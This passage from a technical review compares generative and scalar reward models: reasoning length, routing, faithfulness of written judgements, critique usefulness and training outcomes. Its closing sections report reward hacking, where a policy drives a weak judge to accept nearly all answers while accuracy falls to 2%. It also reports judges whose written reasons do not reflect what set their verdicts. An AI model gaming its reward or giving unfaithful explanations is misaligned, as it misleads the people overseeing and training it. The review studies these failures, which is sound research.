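*Reasoning Is Not Free* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared short and long judgements more directly by using the same models for both. Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters chose between two responses, with thinking mode on and off. The prompt still asked for a short explanation when thinking was off, so the test compared long reasoning with a short written judgement rather than with no explanation at all.

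Across JudgeBench, RewardBench and RewardBench 2, thinking helped most on maths and code, where it also gave the most accuracy for the compute it used. On safety and knowledge questions it helped little and sometimes made the judge less accurate. On three other datasets, the 4-billion-parameter model used between 3.4 times (on WildGuardMix, a safety dataset) and 11.2 times as many tokens with thinking as without it.

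The published examples show how thinking can help or hurt. One maths problem required counting the factors of 7 in the product of the numbers from 1 to 50. The short judgement chose the more detailed solution, even though it missed the second factor of 7 in 49. The thinking judge did the calculation, got 7 + 1 = 8, and chose the correct response. On a medical question about testing a patient's sense of vibration, the short judgement was right. The thinking judge strayed into side issues, such as whether the test should focus on the dominant arm, and chose the wrong response.

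### Choosing when to reason

Since thinking helps only on some queries, the researchers trained a small network, called a router, to decide when to turn it on. The router reads a numerical summary of the query and both responses. Its basic objective is:

maximise E[r(z, a)], subject to E[c(z, a)] ≤ C

Here z is the query with its two responses, and a is the choice between thinking and not thinking. The reward r is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 otherwise, c is the number of tokens used divided by the number in a short judgement, and C is the budget. A budget of 4 therefore allows an average of four times the tokens of a short judgement.

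The full method, RACER, also prepares the router for queries unlike its training data by giving more weight to the examples it handles badly:

weight of example i ∝ exp((mean reward − r_i) / τ)

With τ = 1, the setting in the main tests, an example with a wrong verdict counts about 2.7 times as much as one with a correct verdict.

With a budget of 4, RACER averaged 85.8% accuracy with the 4-billion-parameter judge and 90.0% with the 8-billion-parameter one. The best of three earlier routing methods reached 84.7% and 88.9%. On data like its training set, RACER matched the accuracy of thinking on every query with about half the compute. Letting the judge select when to think didn't work, because the 4-billion-parameter model used thinking on nearly every query.

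A developer could use the same idea for isolated scoring, but the router should choose one mode for all responses to a query. If it chose separately for each response, the model might think before scoring one condolence letter but not another. Thinking may make the model stricter, so a difference between the two scores could come from the mode rather than the letters.

### One long judgement or several short ones

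Hong, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Think-RM* that several short judgements can't replace a long one when the task needs sustained reasoning. If each judgement stops after a few hundred tokens, none of them may get far enough to find a subtle error, and combining them by vote won't help.

Think-RM trained a model without long-reasoning ability to write judgements thousands of tokens long when comparing responses. An existing reasoning model wrote several judgements of each training pair, and the researchers kept the longest one with the correct verdict. They fine-tuned the model on these, then used reinforcement learning to remove needless repetition and improve accuracy. After training on only 6,000 examples, the model scored 8% higher on RM-Bench than both a Bradley–Terry model and a generative model that combined several short judgements.

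This result supports using long reasoning for pairwise judging, but it doesn't isolate the effect of length. The long judgements came from a model that was already good at reasoning, so Think-RM may have learned to check responses better as well as to write more.

A judgement can also be long because the comparison is hard. When Hong and colleagues used one version of Think-RM to train a policy, they divided each verdict's reward by the length of the reasoning, because they took long reasoning as a sign that the responses were close. A win after 1,000 tokens counted half as much as a win after 500. If long judgements mostly occur on hard comparisons, they may be wrong more often even when the extra text helps. A fair test of whether length helps has to vary the length on the same queries.

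In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) varied how much text their judges wrote on the same queries. The judges read only one response at a time. Most of the evidence comes from ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions to maths problems, with an average of 7.56 steps per solution. The judge has to find the first wrong step in a solution or report that there is none.

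The researchers tried three ways of using a reasoning model:

- It checks the whole solution in one run.
- It checks the whole solution eight times, and the majority verdict counts.
- It checks each step in a separate run that includes the problem and all the earlier steps.

The second and third methods take about the same number of runs. The table gives F1 scores, which penalise both missed errors and false alarms. The last column shows the scores for the two methods combined, with eight checks of every step.

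| Judge | One run | Eight votes | Step by step | Step by step, eight votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 54.5 | 60.9 | 64.8 | 73.7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 75.5 | 77.8 | 78.6 | 82.8 |
| QwQ-32B | 74.5 | 76.8 | 79.3 | 82.0 |

Checking each step beat voting by 0.8 to 3.9 points, so how the model uses the extra text matters. Voting repeats the same broad check, while checking each step makes the model examine parts it might otherwise skim. The benefit depended on how hard the problems were. For R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, checking each step raised the score from 67.7 to 75.0 on the competition problems in Omni-MATH but lowered it from 83.9 to 80.3 on the school problems in GSM8K.

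Kim and colleagues conclude that a judge's performance keeps improving as it generates more reasoning tokens. But the extra tokens came from additional runs, so the experiment doesn't show that one longer judgement would have done equally well. The judge also had to locate an error in the benchmark's tasks, which favours checking each step. A reward model for general use has to score the whole response, and some responses, such as a condolence letter, can't be divided into steps that are each right or wrong.

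### More criteria or a deeper check

A longer judgement can cover more criteria or examine fewer criteria more carefully. In *Beyond Length Scaling*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained pairwise judges to do one or the other, starting from Qwen3-8B-Base.

Each broad judgement used for training merged the criteria from two sampled ordinary judgements of the same pair of responses, with duplicates removed. For each deep judgement, a model first solved the user's task and then judged the responses in light of its own solution, on at most about three criteria. The two kinds were similar in length, with the trained broad judge averaging 824 tokens and the deep one 702.

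A third model, Mix-GRM, learned from broad judgements on preference questions and deep ones on questions with a correct answer. The researchers fine-tuned all the models on 9,000 examples and then ran reinforcement learning on 21,000. The table gives average accuracy over five benchmarks, divided into preference and correctness questions.

| Judge | Preference, fine-tuned | Correctness, fine-tuned | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
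|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.2% | 72.2% | 68.9% | 76.4% |
| Broad | 69.3% | 70.2% | 71.0% | 71.5% |
| Deep | 65.9% | 72.8% | 71.0% | 77.7% |
| Mixed | 70.0% | 73.5% | 72.6% | 78.7% |

After fine-tuning, each kind of judgement helped on one type of question and hurt on the other. When a user asked in Japanese whether Afghanistan was a puppet of Pakistan, the broad judge noticed that one response was in English, but the deep judge focused on the history and missed this. On a chemistry question, the deep judge worked out the correct reaction, while the broad judge preferred a wrong response that discussed more of the options.

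After reinforcement learning, the deep judge caught up with the broad one on preference, at 71.0%, and led by 6.2 points on correctness. The evidence that preference questions need breadth is therefore much weaker than the evidence that correctness questions need depth. It comes mainly from the fine-tuned models and from the mixed judge's 1.6-point lead over the other two.

Reinforcement learning also made the mixed judge's choice between the two approaches more consistent. The share of judgements whose structure matched the type of question rose from 73% to 95%, although the reward depended only on the final verdict.

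Adding criteria helped only up to a point. Merging four judgements worked better than merging two, but keeping only the ten most common criteria from the four worked best, probably because the rare ones were often irrelevant.

The method for deep judgements should also work for isolated scoring, because solving the task requires only the query. A developer could have the model write one solution and use it to judge all eight responses in a group, which would take less compute than solving the task eight times. But a mistake in that solution would affect every score.

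### Small judges

Reasoning can help small models more, because their short judgements leave more room for improvement. *Reasoning Is Not Free* found that larger models were already more accurate than smaller ones without thinking, so they had less potential gain from choosing whether to think on each query.

In *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, Jayarao and colleagues (2025) studied even smaller Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, on RewardBench. Thinking raised accuracy by about 10 points and took less than twice the computation. Adding worked examples to the prompt of a non-thinking model helped less and took more than eight times the computation. The extra computation for thinking looks much smaller here than in *Reasoning Is Not Free*, probably in part because the total includes reading the query and responses, which both modes have to do.

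Extra text doesn't help much if the model can't do the underlying task. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's F1 score rose from 14.8 to only 22.1 when it checked each step separately. The score of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on a stronger model's reasoning, rose from 54.5 to 73.7 when it checked every step eight times. A scalar process reward model of the same size scored about the same, 73.5, but it reads each solution only once, while the small reasoning model needed about 60 runs.

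*Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) has a small model read only the response and guess the instruction that produced it. The score is the similarity between the guess and the real instruction. This worked better than prompting small models to judge responses.

The method scores each response alone and suits models that write better than they evaluate. It should be good at detecting a response that ignores the request, since a model reading it would guess the wrong instruction. But it can miss factual errors. A model that reads "The capital of Australia is Sydney" can easily guess the question, so the wrong answer may score as well as the right one.

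### Giving a scalar model the same compute

A fair comparison between long judgements and a scalar model has to account for the extra compute that long judgements need. In best-of-N sampling, a developer with a scalar model can use that compute to sample more answers instead.

Kim and colleagues tested this trade-off on seven benchmarks of maths, code and science. Scalar models chose the best of 64 answers and reasoning models chose the best of only eight, so that both used a similar amount of computation in total. The reasoning models' choices were 4.30 to 6.63% more accurate. Their advantage was clearest on code, where the scalar models' choices got worse as the number of candidates grew. A larger set of candidates is more likely to include a wrong answer that a scalar model overrates.

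However, these reasoning models could probably solve many of the problems themselves. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, one of the three models that wrote the answers, is much weaker than a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Some of the judges' advantage may therefore come from their skill at maths and code rather than from writing a judgement. A developer who already has such a reasoning model could have it answer the questions directly.

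Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, combined a scalar verifier's scores with a count of how often each final answer appeared among the sampled solutions. On competition maths, this combination could match or beat generative verifiers at equal compute. The scalar verifiers were weaker without the count.

This approach works because many solutions to a maths problem end in the same number. Two condolence letters are almost never identical, so a developer can't count how often each one occurs. The result is a good reason to use a scalar model for questions with short, definite answers, but it doesn't show which kind of model to use for open-ended writing.

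### Reasoning effort on research proposals

*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether current models can judge the quality of machine-learning experiments. This task is more open-ended than checking a maths solution, because there is no final answer to look up. But each pair has a definite label, so the researchers could still measure accuracy.

The experiments came from 981 papers that had earned an oral or spotlight presentation at a major conference. A language model described each experiment as a proposal of about 1,050 words, then wrote a second version with one serious flaw. For example, the flawed version might tune one method more than the others, or use a metric that doesn't match the claim. The median edit changed 2.0% of the text. Other model calls checked that the description was faithful and that the edit altered the experiment.

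The researchers removed pairs that were easy for some models, which left 1,858 in the final benchmark. Reviewers with graduate training in machine learning examined 210 pairs, oversampling those that strong models had failed. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that 86% of all pairs in the benchmark were valid. In most of the rejected pairs, the change was real but didn't clearly make the experiment worse. Some of the models' apparent mistakes may therefore be reasonable disagreements.

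In the main test, the model saw both proposals and chose the sounder one. It got credit only if it chose correctly with the proposals shown in each order, so random guessing would score 25%. Claude Opus 5 scored 77.9%. Claude Fable 5 scored about 79%, with Opus 5's answers used for the 7.8% of pairs that Fable 5 declined to judge.

On 1,000 of the pairs, the researchers varied the reasoning effort, which controls how much a model writes before answering. Every model's accuracy improved with more effort, but the gains shrank at higher settings. More effort also didn't make up for a weaker model. Opus 5 at its lowest setting matched or beat most of the other models at their highest.

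The models' reasoning helps explain why writing a longer judgement has limits. When a model chose the flawed proposal, it had often noticed the relevant issue but dismissed it as standard practice, or treated a detailed description as a sign of rigour. On a harder subset of 896 pairs, telling the model that one proposal contained a flaw raised accuracy considerably, and naming the type of flaw raised it further. In many cases the model had the knowledge it needed but gave the flaw too little weight.

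The order of the proposals had a similar effect. The researchers examined cases in which a model was right in only one of the two orders. In 85.5% of them, the model's reasoning identified the exact flaw and explained why it mattered in the order it got right, but missed or excused that flaw in the other.

Scoring each proposal alone removes the order effect, but it made the task harder overall. Ebadian and colleagues had each model rate every proposal three times from 0 to 100 and averaged the ratings. A pair counted as correct if the original got the higher average, and a tie counted as half, so random guessing would score 50%.

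| | Isolated scoring |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 68.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.6% |
| Drop from pairwise accuracy, all models | 4 to 19 points |

For this comparison, the researchers scored the pairwise verdicts separately in each order, so that chance accuracy was 50% for both methods. Isolated scoring did worse, even though it averaged three ratings and the pairwise test used only one verdict per order. Isolated scoring still did worse when the researchers gave the model a fixed list of criteria for each item.

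The two methods also succeeded on largely different pairs, with correlations of only 0.17 to 0.26. A model that can find a flaw when comparing a proposal with a sound version may miss the same flaw when judging the proposal alone. Without the sound version, it has to work out which of many design choices to check.

Scoring each proposal separately is hard in this test because the two are almost identical. Responses that a policy samples for the same query usually differ much more, so scoring them separately may do less harm. The researchers varied reasoning effort only in the pairwise test. Rating each proposal alone at every effort setting would show whether longer reasoning can make up for not comparing the two directly.

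## What the written text is worth apart from the score

Many papers call generative reward models interpretable, because a person can read the judgement as well as the score. The word covers three different claims:

- The judgement is accurate. Its statements about the response are true, and it leaves out nothing important.
- The judgement produced the score, so the reasons it gives are the ones that counted.
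- The judgement is useful to a person or a model revising the response.

A written judgement can be accurate and useful without explaining the score. Suppose a model gives an answer about two-week-old rice a 2 because the answer is only one sentence long, but writes that two weeks is too long to keep rice. The judgement is correct and would help someone fix the answer, but a developer who read it wouldn't learn that the model penalises short answers.

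### Whether the judgement is accurate

Song and colleagues had GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 pass or fail 1,000 of IRPM's judgements on three criteria. On average, the two models passed 90.3% of the judgements for coverage, 95.9% for factual correctness and 86.0% for relevance to the score.

These figures are encouraging, but they depend on how good the checkers are. A model that overlooks a subtle error in a proof will probably also pass a judgement that overlooked it, and Kohli's panel of nine judges showed how often different models make the same mistakes. Planting errors in some of the judgements and counting how many of those the checkers passed would show how reliable the figures are.

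Comparing judgements with what people wrote is a harder test. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *EnGRICH* for models that compare two responses. They used pairs from HelpSteer3, whose annotators explained their preferences in writing. Whenever a model had picked the right response, GPT-5.5 identified the decisive reasons in the model's judgement and in the human explanation, and calculated an F1 score for the overlap. The researchers counted a judgement as unreliable if its score was 0.5 or less. On pairs that all the compared models had judged correctly, they also measured the overlap between all the claims, including minor ones.

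| Model | Right verdicts with unreliable reasons | Overlap of all claims (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reasons not rewarded | 34.2% | 14.5% |
| Qwen3-4B, reasons rewarded | 28.1% | 18.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, reasons not rewarded | 25.8% | 15.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B, reasons rewarded | 17.1% | 19.4% |

Between a sixth and a third of the correct verdicts therefore came with reasons that didn't match the ones people gave. Those reasons weren't necessarily bad. If an annotator gives one decisive reason and the model gives that reason and two others, precision is 1/3 and recall is 1. The F1 score is then 0.5, which is low enough for the judgement to count as unreliable. Annotators also leave out valid points, which probably explains some of the very low overlap in the last column. Two people explaining the same preference might not overlap much more, and measuring their overlap would provide a baseline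 for these figures.

The table also shows what changed when training rewarded the reasons. Training on verdicts alone gives a model the full reward for picking the right response, even if its reasons are wrong. Li and colleagues therefore trained two helper models, together called MetaCritic, on 12,000 pairs with human explanations. One lists up to five points that a good judgement of the pair should make. The other labels each point as correctly made, missing or contradicted. If m, u and e are the numbers of points with each label, the quality of the judgement is:

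q = 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

A judgement that makes two points, misses one and contradicts one has a q of 4/7, or about 0.57. A judgement with the right verdict earns 1 + 0.5q, which is about 1.29 here, and one with the wrong verdict earns 0 however good its reasons are. When all the sampled judgements reach the right verdict, GRPO can still reinforce the ones with better reasons. MetaCritic also provided rewards for another 48,000 pairs that had no human explanations.

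Rewarding the reasons reduced the share of unreliable judgements by 6.1 points for the smaller model and 8.7 for the larger one. It also raised their average accuracy over seven benchmarks by 2.3 and 2.2 points respectively, so better reasons seem to lead to better verdicts. Some of the improvement in the reasons may be specific to HelpSteer3, because the models could have learned what its annotators tend to mention.

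### Whether the judgement produced the score

Song and colleagues also had GPT-5 guess the scores of 2,000 judgements from the text alone. The guesses had a correlation of 0.89 with the real scores, or 0.91 when only their order counted. The researchers conclude that the judgements are generally faithful.

Even with a correlation of 0.89, the guesses can differ from the real scores by enough to matter. If the real scores had a standard deviation of 2 points, the guesses would typically be off by about 0.9 points, even after the best linear adjustment. The real scores of two responses to the same query can easily differ by less than that.

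The test also can't show that the text produced the score, only that the two agree. A model might find a response's faults as it writes and then choose a score to fit. Or it might settle on a low score at once, perhaps because the response is short, and then write a justification. GPT-5 could guess the score equally well in both cases. It could probably also guess the scores in DeepSeek's hinted judgements, where the model had been told which response was best before it started writing.

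Putting the score after the written judgement doesn't ensure that the score is based on it. In IRPM's formula, the score is computed from the query and the response as well as the judgement, so the model can score the response directly without using the judgement. If IRPM also reasons in hidden text first, the score may already be determined before the visible judgement begins.

A direct test would edit the judgement and see whether the score moves:

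1. Take a finished judgement and remove its score.
2. Change one of its findings so that the text supports a different score, leaving the query and response as they were.
3. Have the same model continue from the edited text and write only a score.
4. Repeat this many times, and compare the scores with those that follow the original text and a paraphrase with the same meaning.

If c is the original judgement and c′ the edited one, the effect of the edit is:

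effect = E[s | x, y, c′] − E[s | x, y, c]

In the rice example, the edited judgement could state that two weeks is within the usual advice. If the average score rises from 2 to 8, the score depends on the text. If it stays at 2, the model is basing the score on the response or on what it learned about rice in training. A developer might prefer that result, since the edited statement is false, but it would mean the judgement doesn't reveal what determined the score. Even a large effect would only show that the score depends on the text. The length of the response could still have influenced which faults the model wrote about.

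Some existing results come close to this test. CE-RM's scores varied more when it wrote new criteria each time, so the criteria do affect the score. CLoud's score for a response barely changed from one critique to the next, but the critiques may have been very similar.

*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found that judges generally became less consistent when they had to give a verdict with no explanation, on both easy and hard questions. This suggests that writing affects the verdict, as do the accuracy gains from writing a judgement. But removing the text also removes the computation that went into it, so the result doesn't show that the particular reasons a judge writes matter.

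Other researchers change something irrelevant in the prompt and check how this affects the explanation. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, had five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters choose between two summaries of a document. In most tests, the summaries were paraphrases of each other. The researchers labelled one summary as written by a language model and the other as written by older software, then swapped or removed the labels.

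The explanations changed a lot even when the verdict stayed the same. The paper reports a change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is more likely to be the share of explanations that changed by more than a set amount, a measure the paper also defines, than an average distance. By the paper's formula, an average distance that high would mean the explanations were closer to opposites than to similar texts. About 43% of Mistral-7B's explanations used language that fitted the label, as did about 25 to 35% of Llama-3.1-8B's. For the other three models, the share was 10% or below.

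In the basic version of this test, the models gave their verdict before their explanation, so the explanation couldn't have produced it. Generative reward models write the explanation first, so their judgements may be more faithful. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) also asks for the verdict first, but it measures how often changing a label changes the verdict and how often the written reason mentions the label, which would work with either order. If the label often changes the verdict but the reasons rarely mention it, the reasons are leaving out a real cause.

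Tapwal and colleagues also tried to make the models rely on their own text. Each model was told to write notes on each criterion, quoting evidence, and then score the summaries using only those notes. With this prompt, the models changed 5 to 22% of their verdicts when the researchers corrected swapped labels afterwards, compared with 76 to 85% with the basic prompt. However, the published prompt still includes the document and both summaries, so the model can draw on the summaries directly.

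### Whether the judgement helps with revision

In *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could use judgements to improve their answers. Their benchmark, JETTS, covers maths, code and instruction following. A model wrote an answer, and a judge scored that answer alone and explained the score. The model could then revise its answer up to nine times. At the end, the judge picked the best version.

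The researchers compared the revised answers with two simpler options: keeping the first answer, and having the judge pick from ten answers written without feedback. They divided performance after revision by that of the better option, so a ratio above 1 would mean that revision was worthwhile. The average ratios for the six judges ranged from 0.941 to 0.996. This test is strict because it always compares revision with the better of two noisy results, and 0.996 may mean no real harm, but revision showed no clear benefit with any of the judges.

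The researchers read more than 100 of the revisions and found that style counted for too much in the judgements. Some wrong answers got high scores because they were easy to follow. Other judgements criticised small points of style in correct answers, and the model sometimes replaced a correct answer with a wrong one in response.

These judges date from 2024, and newer ones may do better. In *EnGRICH*, two other language models edited answers using the judgements, and judgements from the paper's own method improved the answers more than those from the other trained judges. But each judge first picked which two of eight candidate answers to edit, and the researchers measured improvement over a single unedited answer, so some of the gain comes from picking good candidates.

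Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, trained a model to write useful critiques without scores. The model wrote four critiques of each response, and Qwen3-8B revised the response once with each critique. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, read the whole exchange and rated it from 1 to 10. For a high rating, the critique had to identify a real weakness, and the revision had to reduce that weakness by following the critique. The researchers used these ratings as the reward in GRPO.

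They tested the critiques on WritingBench, a set of writing tasks with an automatic evaluator. Qwen3-8B's first drafts averaged 72.33.

| Feedback given to Qwen3-8B | Gain after one revision |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| Generic advice | +1.01 |
| Trained model's critique of a different response | +0.55 |
| Critique by untrained gpt-oss-120B | +1.49 |
| Critique by a model rewarded for critique quality | +1.90 |
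| Critique by a model rewarded for any improvement | +2.11 |
| Critique by a model rewarded for targeted improvement | +2.78 |

Revising the draft again without a critique gained 0.97 points, so the best critiques added about 1.8 points beyond that, and those from the much larger untrained model added only about 0.5. A critique can also look good without being useful. In a separate test, a judge rated larger models' critiques more highly, but these led to little extra improvement on average.

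The trained model doesn't score responses, so this result doesn't show that a reward model's judgements would help as much. Training one model both to score responses and to write critiques that help revise them could also cause a conflict. The reward is higher for critiques that Qwen3-8B can act on, so the model may learn to leave out a serious fault that Qwen3-8B can't fix. A reward model should mention that fault and lower the score.

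All these experiments measured whether the text helps another model. To test whether it helps people, researchers could ask reviewers to check responses with and without the judgements, and count the errors they catch. They should also count the errors that reviewers miss because they trusted a judgement that wrongly described the response as correct.

### What developers can learn from reading the judgements

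Reading judgements can help developers find a reward model's mistakes. If a judgement claims that a correct function contains a bug, a developer can check the function and see that the model was wrong. That error would be much harder to find from a score of 3 with no explanation. Developers can also search thousands of judgements for patterns, such as frequent praise for the detail in false answers.

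The written judgements are weak evidence that a reward model is unbiased. A model that favours long responses may call them thorough and never mention length. To check for this bias, a developer has to pad some responses without improving them and see whether their scores rise. This test doesn't need the written text, so it works on a scalar model too.

Written reasons can be useful even when they only justify a decision already made. People also justify decisions after making them, and organisations still require written reasons because others can then challenge them. This is a good argument for keeping the judgements, but only if someone reads them. Scoring eight responses to each of 10,000 queries produces 80,000 judgements, far more than a team can read, and training uses only the scores.

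Developers therefore need a way to choose which judgements to read. They could have a second model guess each score from the text, as GPT-5 did for IRPM, and read the judgements where the guess is furthest from the real score, since the text of those judgements doesn't account for the score.

They could also use the second model's score as the reward. That model never sees the response, so only the written judgement could affect its score. This would make the reward less accurate if the first model often detects faults that it doesn't write down. It also wouldn't remove a bias already in the text, such as calling every long response thorough.

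## Using the scores as the reward in training

A benchmark tests a reward model on a fixed set of responses, but in training the responses change as the policy shifts towards whatever scores well. Suppose a reward model ranks 95% of condolence letters correctly but gives top marks to any letter that quotes a poem. Few letters in a benchmark quote poems, so the flaw hardly affects the model's accuracy. But a policy that happens to quote a poem during training gets a high reward and does it more often. Eventually every letter contains a poem, and the reward model can no longer tell good letters from bad ones. Researchers call it reward hacking when the scores rise while the quality they should measure stays flat or falls.

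### How well accuracy predicts the outcome

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how closely a reward model's accuracy matches the results of using it. They trained ten scalar reward models on the same preference data, reversing a different share of the labels for each. They then treated one model as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect versions of it. Repeating this with each model as the standard gave 90 combinations. For each combination, they calculated how much of the possible improvement a policy achieved:

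share of improvement = (J_proxy − J_start) / (J_gold − J_start)

Each J is a policy's average score under the standard. J_start is for the starting policy, J_proxy for a policy optimised for the imperfect model, and J_gold for a policy optimised for the standard.

Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this share for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. More accurate reward models usually gave better policies, but models with similar accuracy sometimes gave very different ones. Real reward models also differ in their base models and training methods, not just in label noise, so their accuracy may predict policy quality even less well.

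Some loss is unavoidable even if the reward model has no flaw to exploit. Suppose each score r is the true quality r* plus independent random noise z:

r = r* + z

If r* and z are normally distributed with variances σ_r² and σ², the share of a higher score that reflects higher quality is:

d = σ_r² / (σ_r² + σ²)

When true quality and noise contribute equally to the variance of the scores, the model ranks 75% of pairs correctly and d, the share of the variance that comes from true quality, is 0.5. Responses that score 2 points above average are then only 1 point better on average, because noise raised many of their scores. At 90% accuracy, d is about 0.9.

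This kind of noise makes the improvement smaller, but higher-scoring responses are still better on average. In some of the experiments, however, the true score fell as best-of-N sampling chose from more responses. This suggests that the errors were concentrated among the highest-scoring responses, a pattern that average accuracy doesn't reveal.

Better tests can predict training outcomes more accurately. For PPO, pairs of a very good response and a middling one predicted the outcome best, probably because training moves the policy towards the top of the quality range. Using five responses per query instead of two raised the correlation only from 0.64 to 0.67. Malik and colleagues report that RewardBench 2 scores correlate highly with results in both best-of-N sampling and PPO. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) cites evidence that a reward model's worst results predict training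 outcomes better than its average does, which makes sense if the policy moves towards responses that the reward model misjudges.

### Policies trained with CE-RM and IRPM

Hu and colleagues used CE-RM-4B to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO for 250 steps on 50,000 queries. They tested the policy on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user queries on which a language model compares the policy's answers with a baseline's. Version 2 of Arena-Hard has separate sections for hard prompts and creative writing.

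| Source of the reward | Group size | Arena-Hard | v2 hard prompts | v2 creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original Qwen3-8B) | – | 66.5 | 9.8 | 14.4 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 4 | 75.0 | 13.4 | 27.1 |
| CE-RM without unified criteria | 4 | 71.0 | 12.9 | 37.6 |
| CE-RM-4B | 4 | 75.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 |
| CE-RM-4B, average of four judgements | 4 | 78.3 | 17.6 | 48.0 |
| CompassJudger1-32B | 8 | 74.7 | 13.6 | 39.4 |
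| CE-RM without unified criteria | 8 | 72.1 | 13.5 | 39.9 |
| CE-RM-4B | 8 | 77.6 | 18.2 | 49.1 |

With a group size of 8, unified criteria added 5.5 points on the original Arena-Hard and 9.2 on creative writing. The confidence intervals are about 2 points either way, so these differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

Averaging four judgements of each response added 5.1 points on creative writing. The gains on the other two tests were smaller, and their confidence intervals overlap. Doubling the group size to 8 worked about as well as averaging. It needs 8 judgements per query instead of 16, but the policy has to write twice as many responses.

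Benchmark accuracy can be a poor guide to training results. CompassJudger1-32B, an older and larger model that also scores each response on its own, averaged 56.5% accuracy over five benchmarks, against 77.4% for CE-RM-4B, though frequent ties may have lowered its average. With a group size of 4, the policy trained with CompassJudger1-32B scored only 0.7 points lower than the one trained with CE-RM-4B on the original Arena-Hard, but 15.8 points lower on creative writing.

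On Arena-Hard, CE-RM's policy improved most in creative writing. It scored twice as high as the larger Qwen3-14B, which got 24.7 without this training. The policy may have become a much better writer or learned to produce text that language models rate highly. Arena-Hard can't distinguish the two, because its judge is also a language model.

Song and colleagues avoided this problem by testing on MMLU-Pro, which has fixed answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions from the dataset WebInstruct, and the 32-billion-parameter IRPM scored the responses without reference answers. Accuracy on MMLU-Pro rose from 47.9% to 54.0%, and to 56.6% when they averaged four judgements per response. With Qwen2.5-14B as the policy, accuracy rose from 53.3% to 65.0% on MMLU-Pro and from 31.3% to 44.9% on the science questions in GPQA. Earlier training that checked responses against WebInstruct's reference answers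 had reached 66.6% on MMLU-Pro and 43.4% on GPQA, using four times as much data.

IRPM's rewards therefore worked about as well as rewards based on known answers. But this IRPM is built on Qwen3-32B, which is newer and larger than either policy and can probably answer many of the questions itself. The result is weaker evidence about reward models that are no stronger than their policies. Some of the improvement may also come from learning to reason at greater length or to present answers properly. A training run that rewarded only the format would show how much.

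Training with IRPM as the reward produced a better policy than training with RRM-32B or Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, although both score higher on RewardBench. RRM-32B, a pairwise model that reasons at length, beats IRPM-32B by 1.4 to 5.8 points on RewardBench, RM-Bench, JudgeBench and PPE Correctness. Its accuracy comes from direct comparisons, and turning a few comparisons per response into ratings probably loses some of it. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, a scalar model, scored 93.8% on RewardBench to IRPM's 87.3%, but only 54.7% on PPE Correctness, which includes questions from MMLU-Pro. PPE Correctness was therefore a better guide than RewardBench to this training run.

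### Training time

Song and colleagues also measured how long training took with three reward models built on Qwen3-32B, using the same hardware.

| Reward model | Training the reward model | Training the policy | Scoring time per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 21 hours | 38 hours | 133 seconds |
| IRPM | 82 hours | 47 hours | 210 seconds |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 hours | 108 hours | 560 seconds |

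IRPM took 22 hours longer to train than RM-R1, but training the policy took 61 fewer hours with IRPM. The scalar model was the fastest at every stage. Its average advantage over IRPM per policy shrinks if a developer trains several policies with the same reward model, since each further policy takes only 9 hours longer with IRPM.

IRPM's compute saving over pairwise models depends on using one judgement per response. Song and colleagues report a better policy than RM-R1's only when IRPM averaged four judgements, which they describe as using the same computational budget as the pairwise models. Their results therefore show that IRPM can use less compute than RM-R1, or produce a better policy with the same compute, but not both at once.

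### Higher scores without more right answers

Reward hacking is easiest to measure on questions whose correct answers are known but hidden from the judge. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small Qwen2.5 policies on the school maths problems in GSM8K. The judge was given a problem and one solution and asked whether the final answer was correct, and the reward depended on how strongly it favoured "Yes" over "No". Wang then counted how many answers were actually correct.

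| Judge | Policy | Judge accepts, before and after | Correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.5B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

These figures are for 200 new problems, before training and after 150 steps. With the weakest judge, the policy ended up answering almost every problem incorrectly, and the judge accepted every answer. With the strongest judge, accuracy stayed the same while the judge's acceptance rate rose by about 11 or 12 points.

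Wang repeated the training with a reward for answers that were actually correct. This raised the larger policy's accuracy by 5.4 points, so the 7B judge caused that policy's earlier flat result. The smaller policy still showed no detectable improvement, so its flat result may have had other causes.

Better judges were generally harder to fool, but their accuracy at the start was an imperfect guide. Wang measured the outcome as:

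h = (F − F_0) / (1 − F_0)

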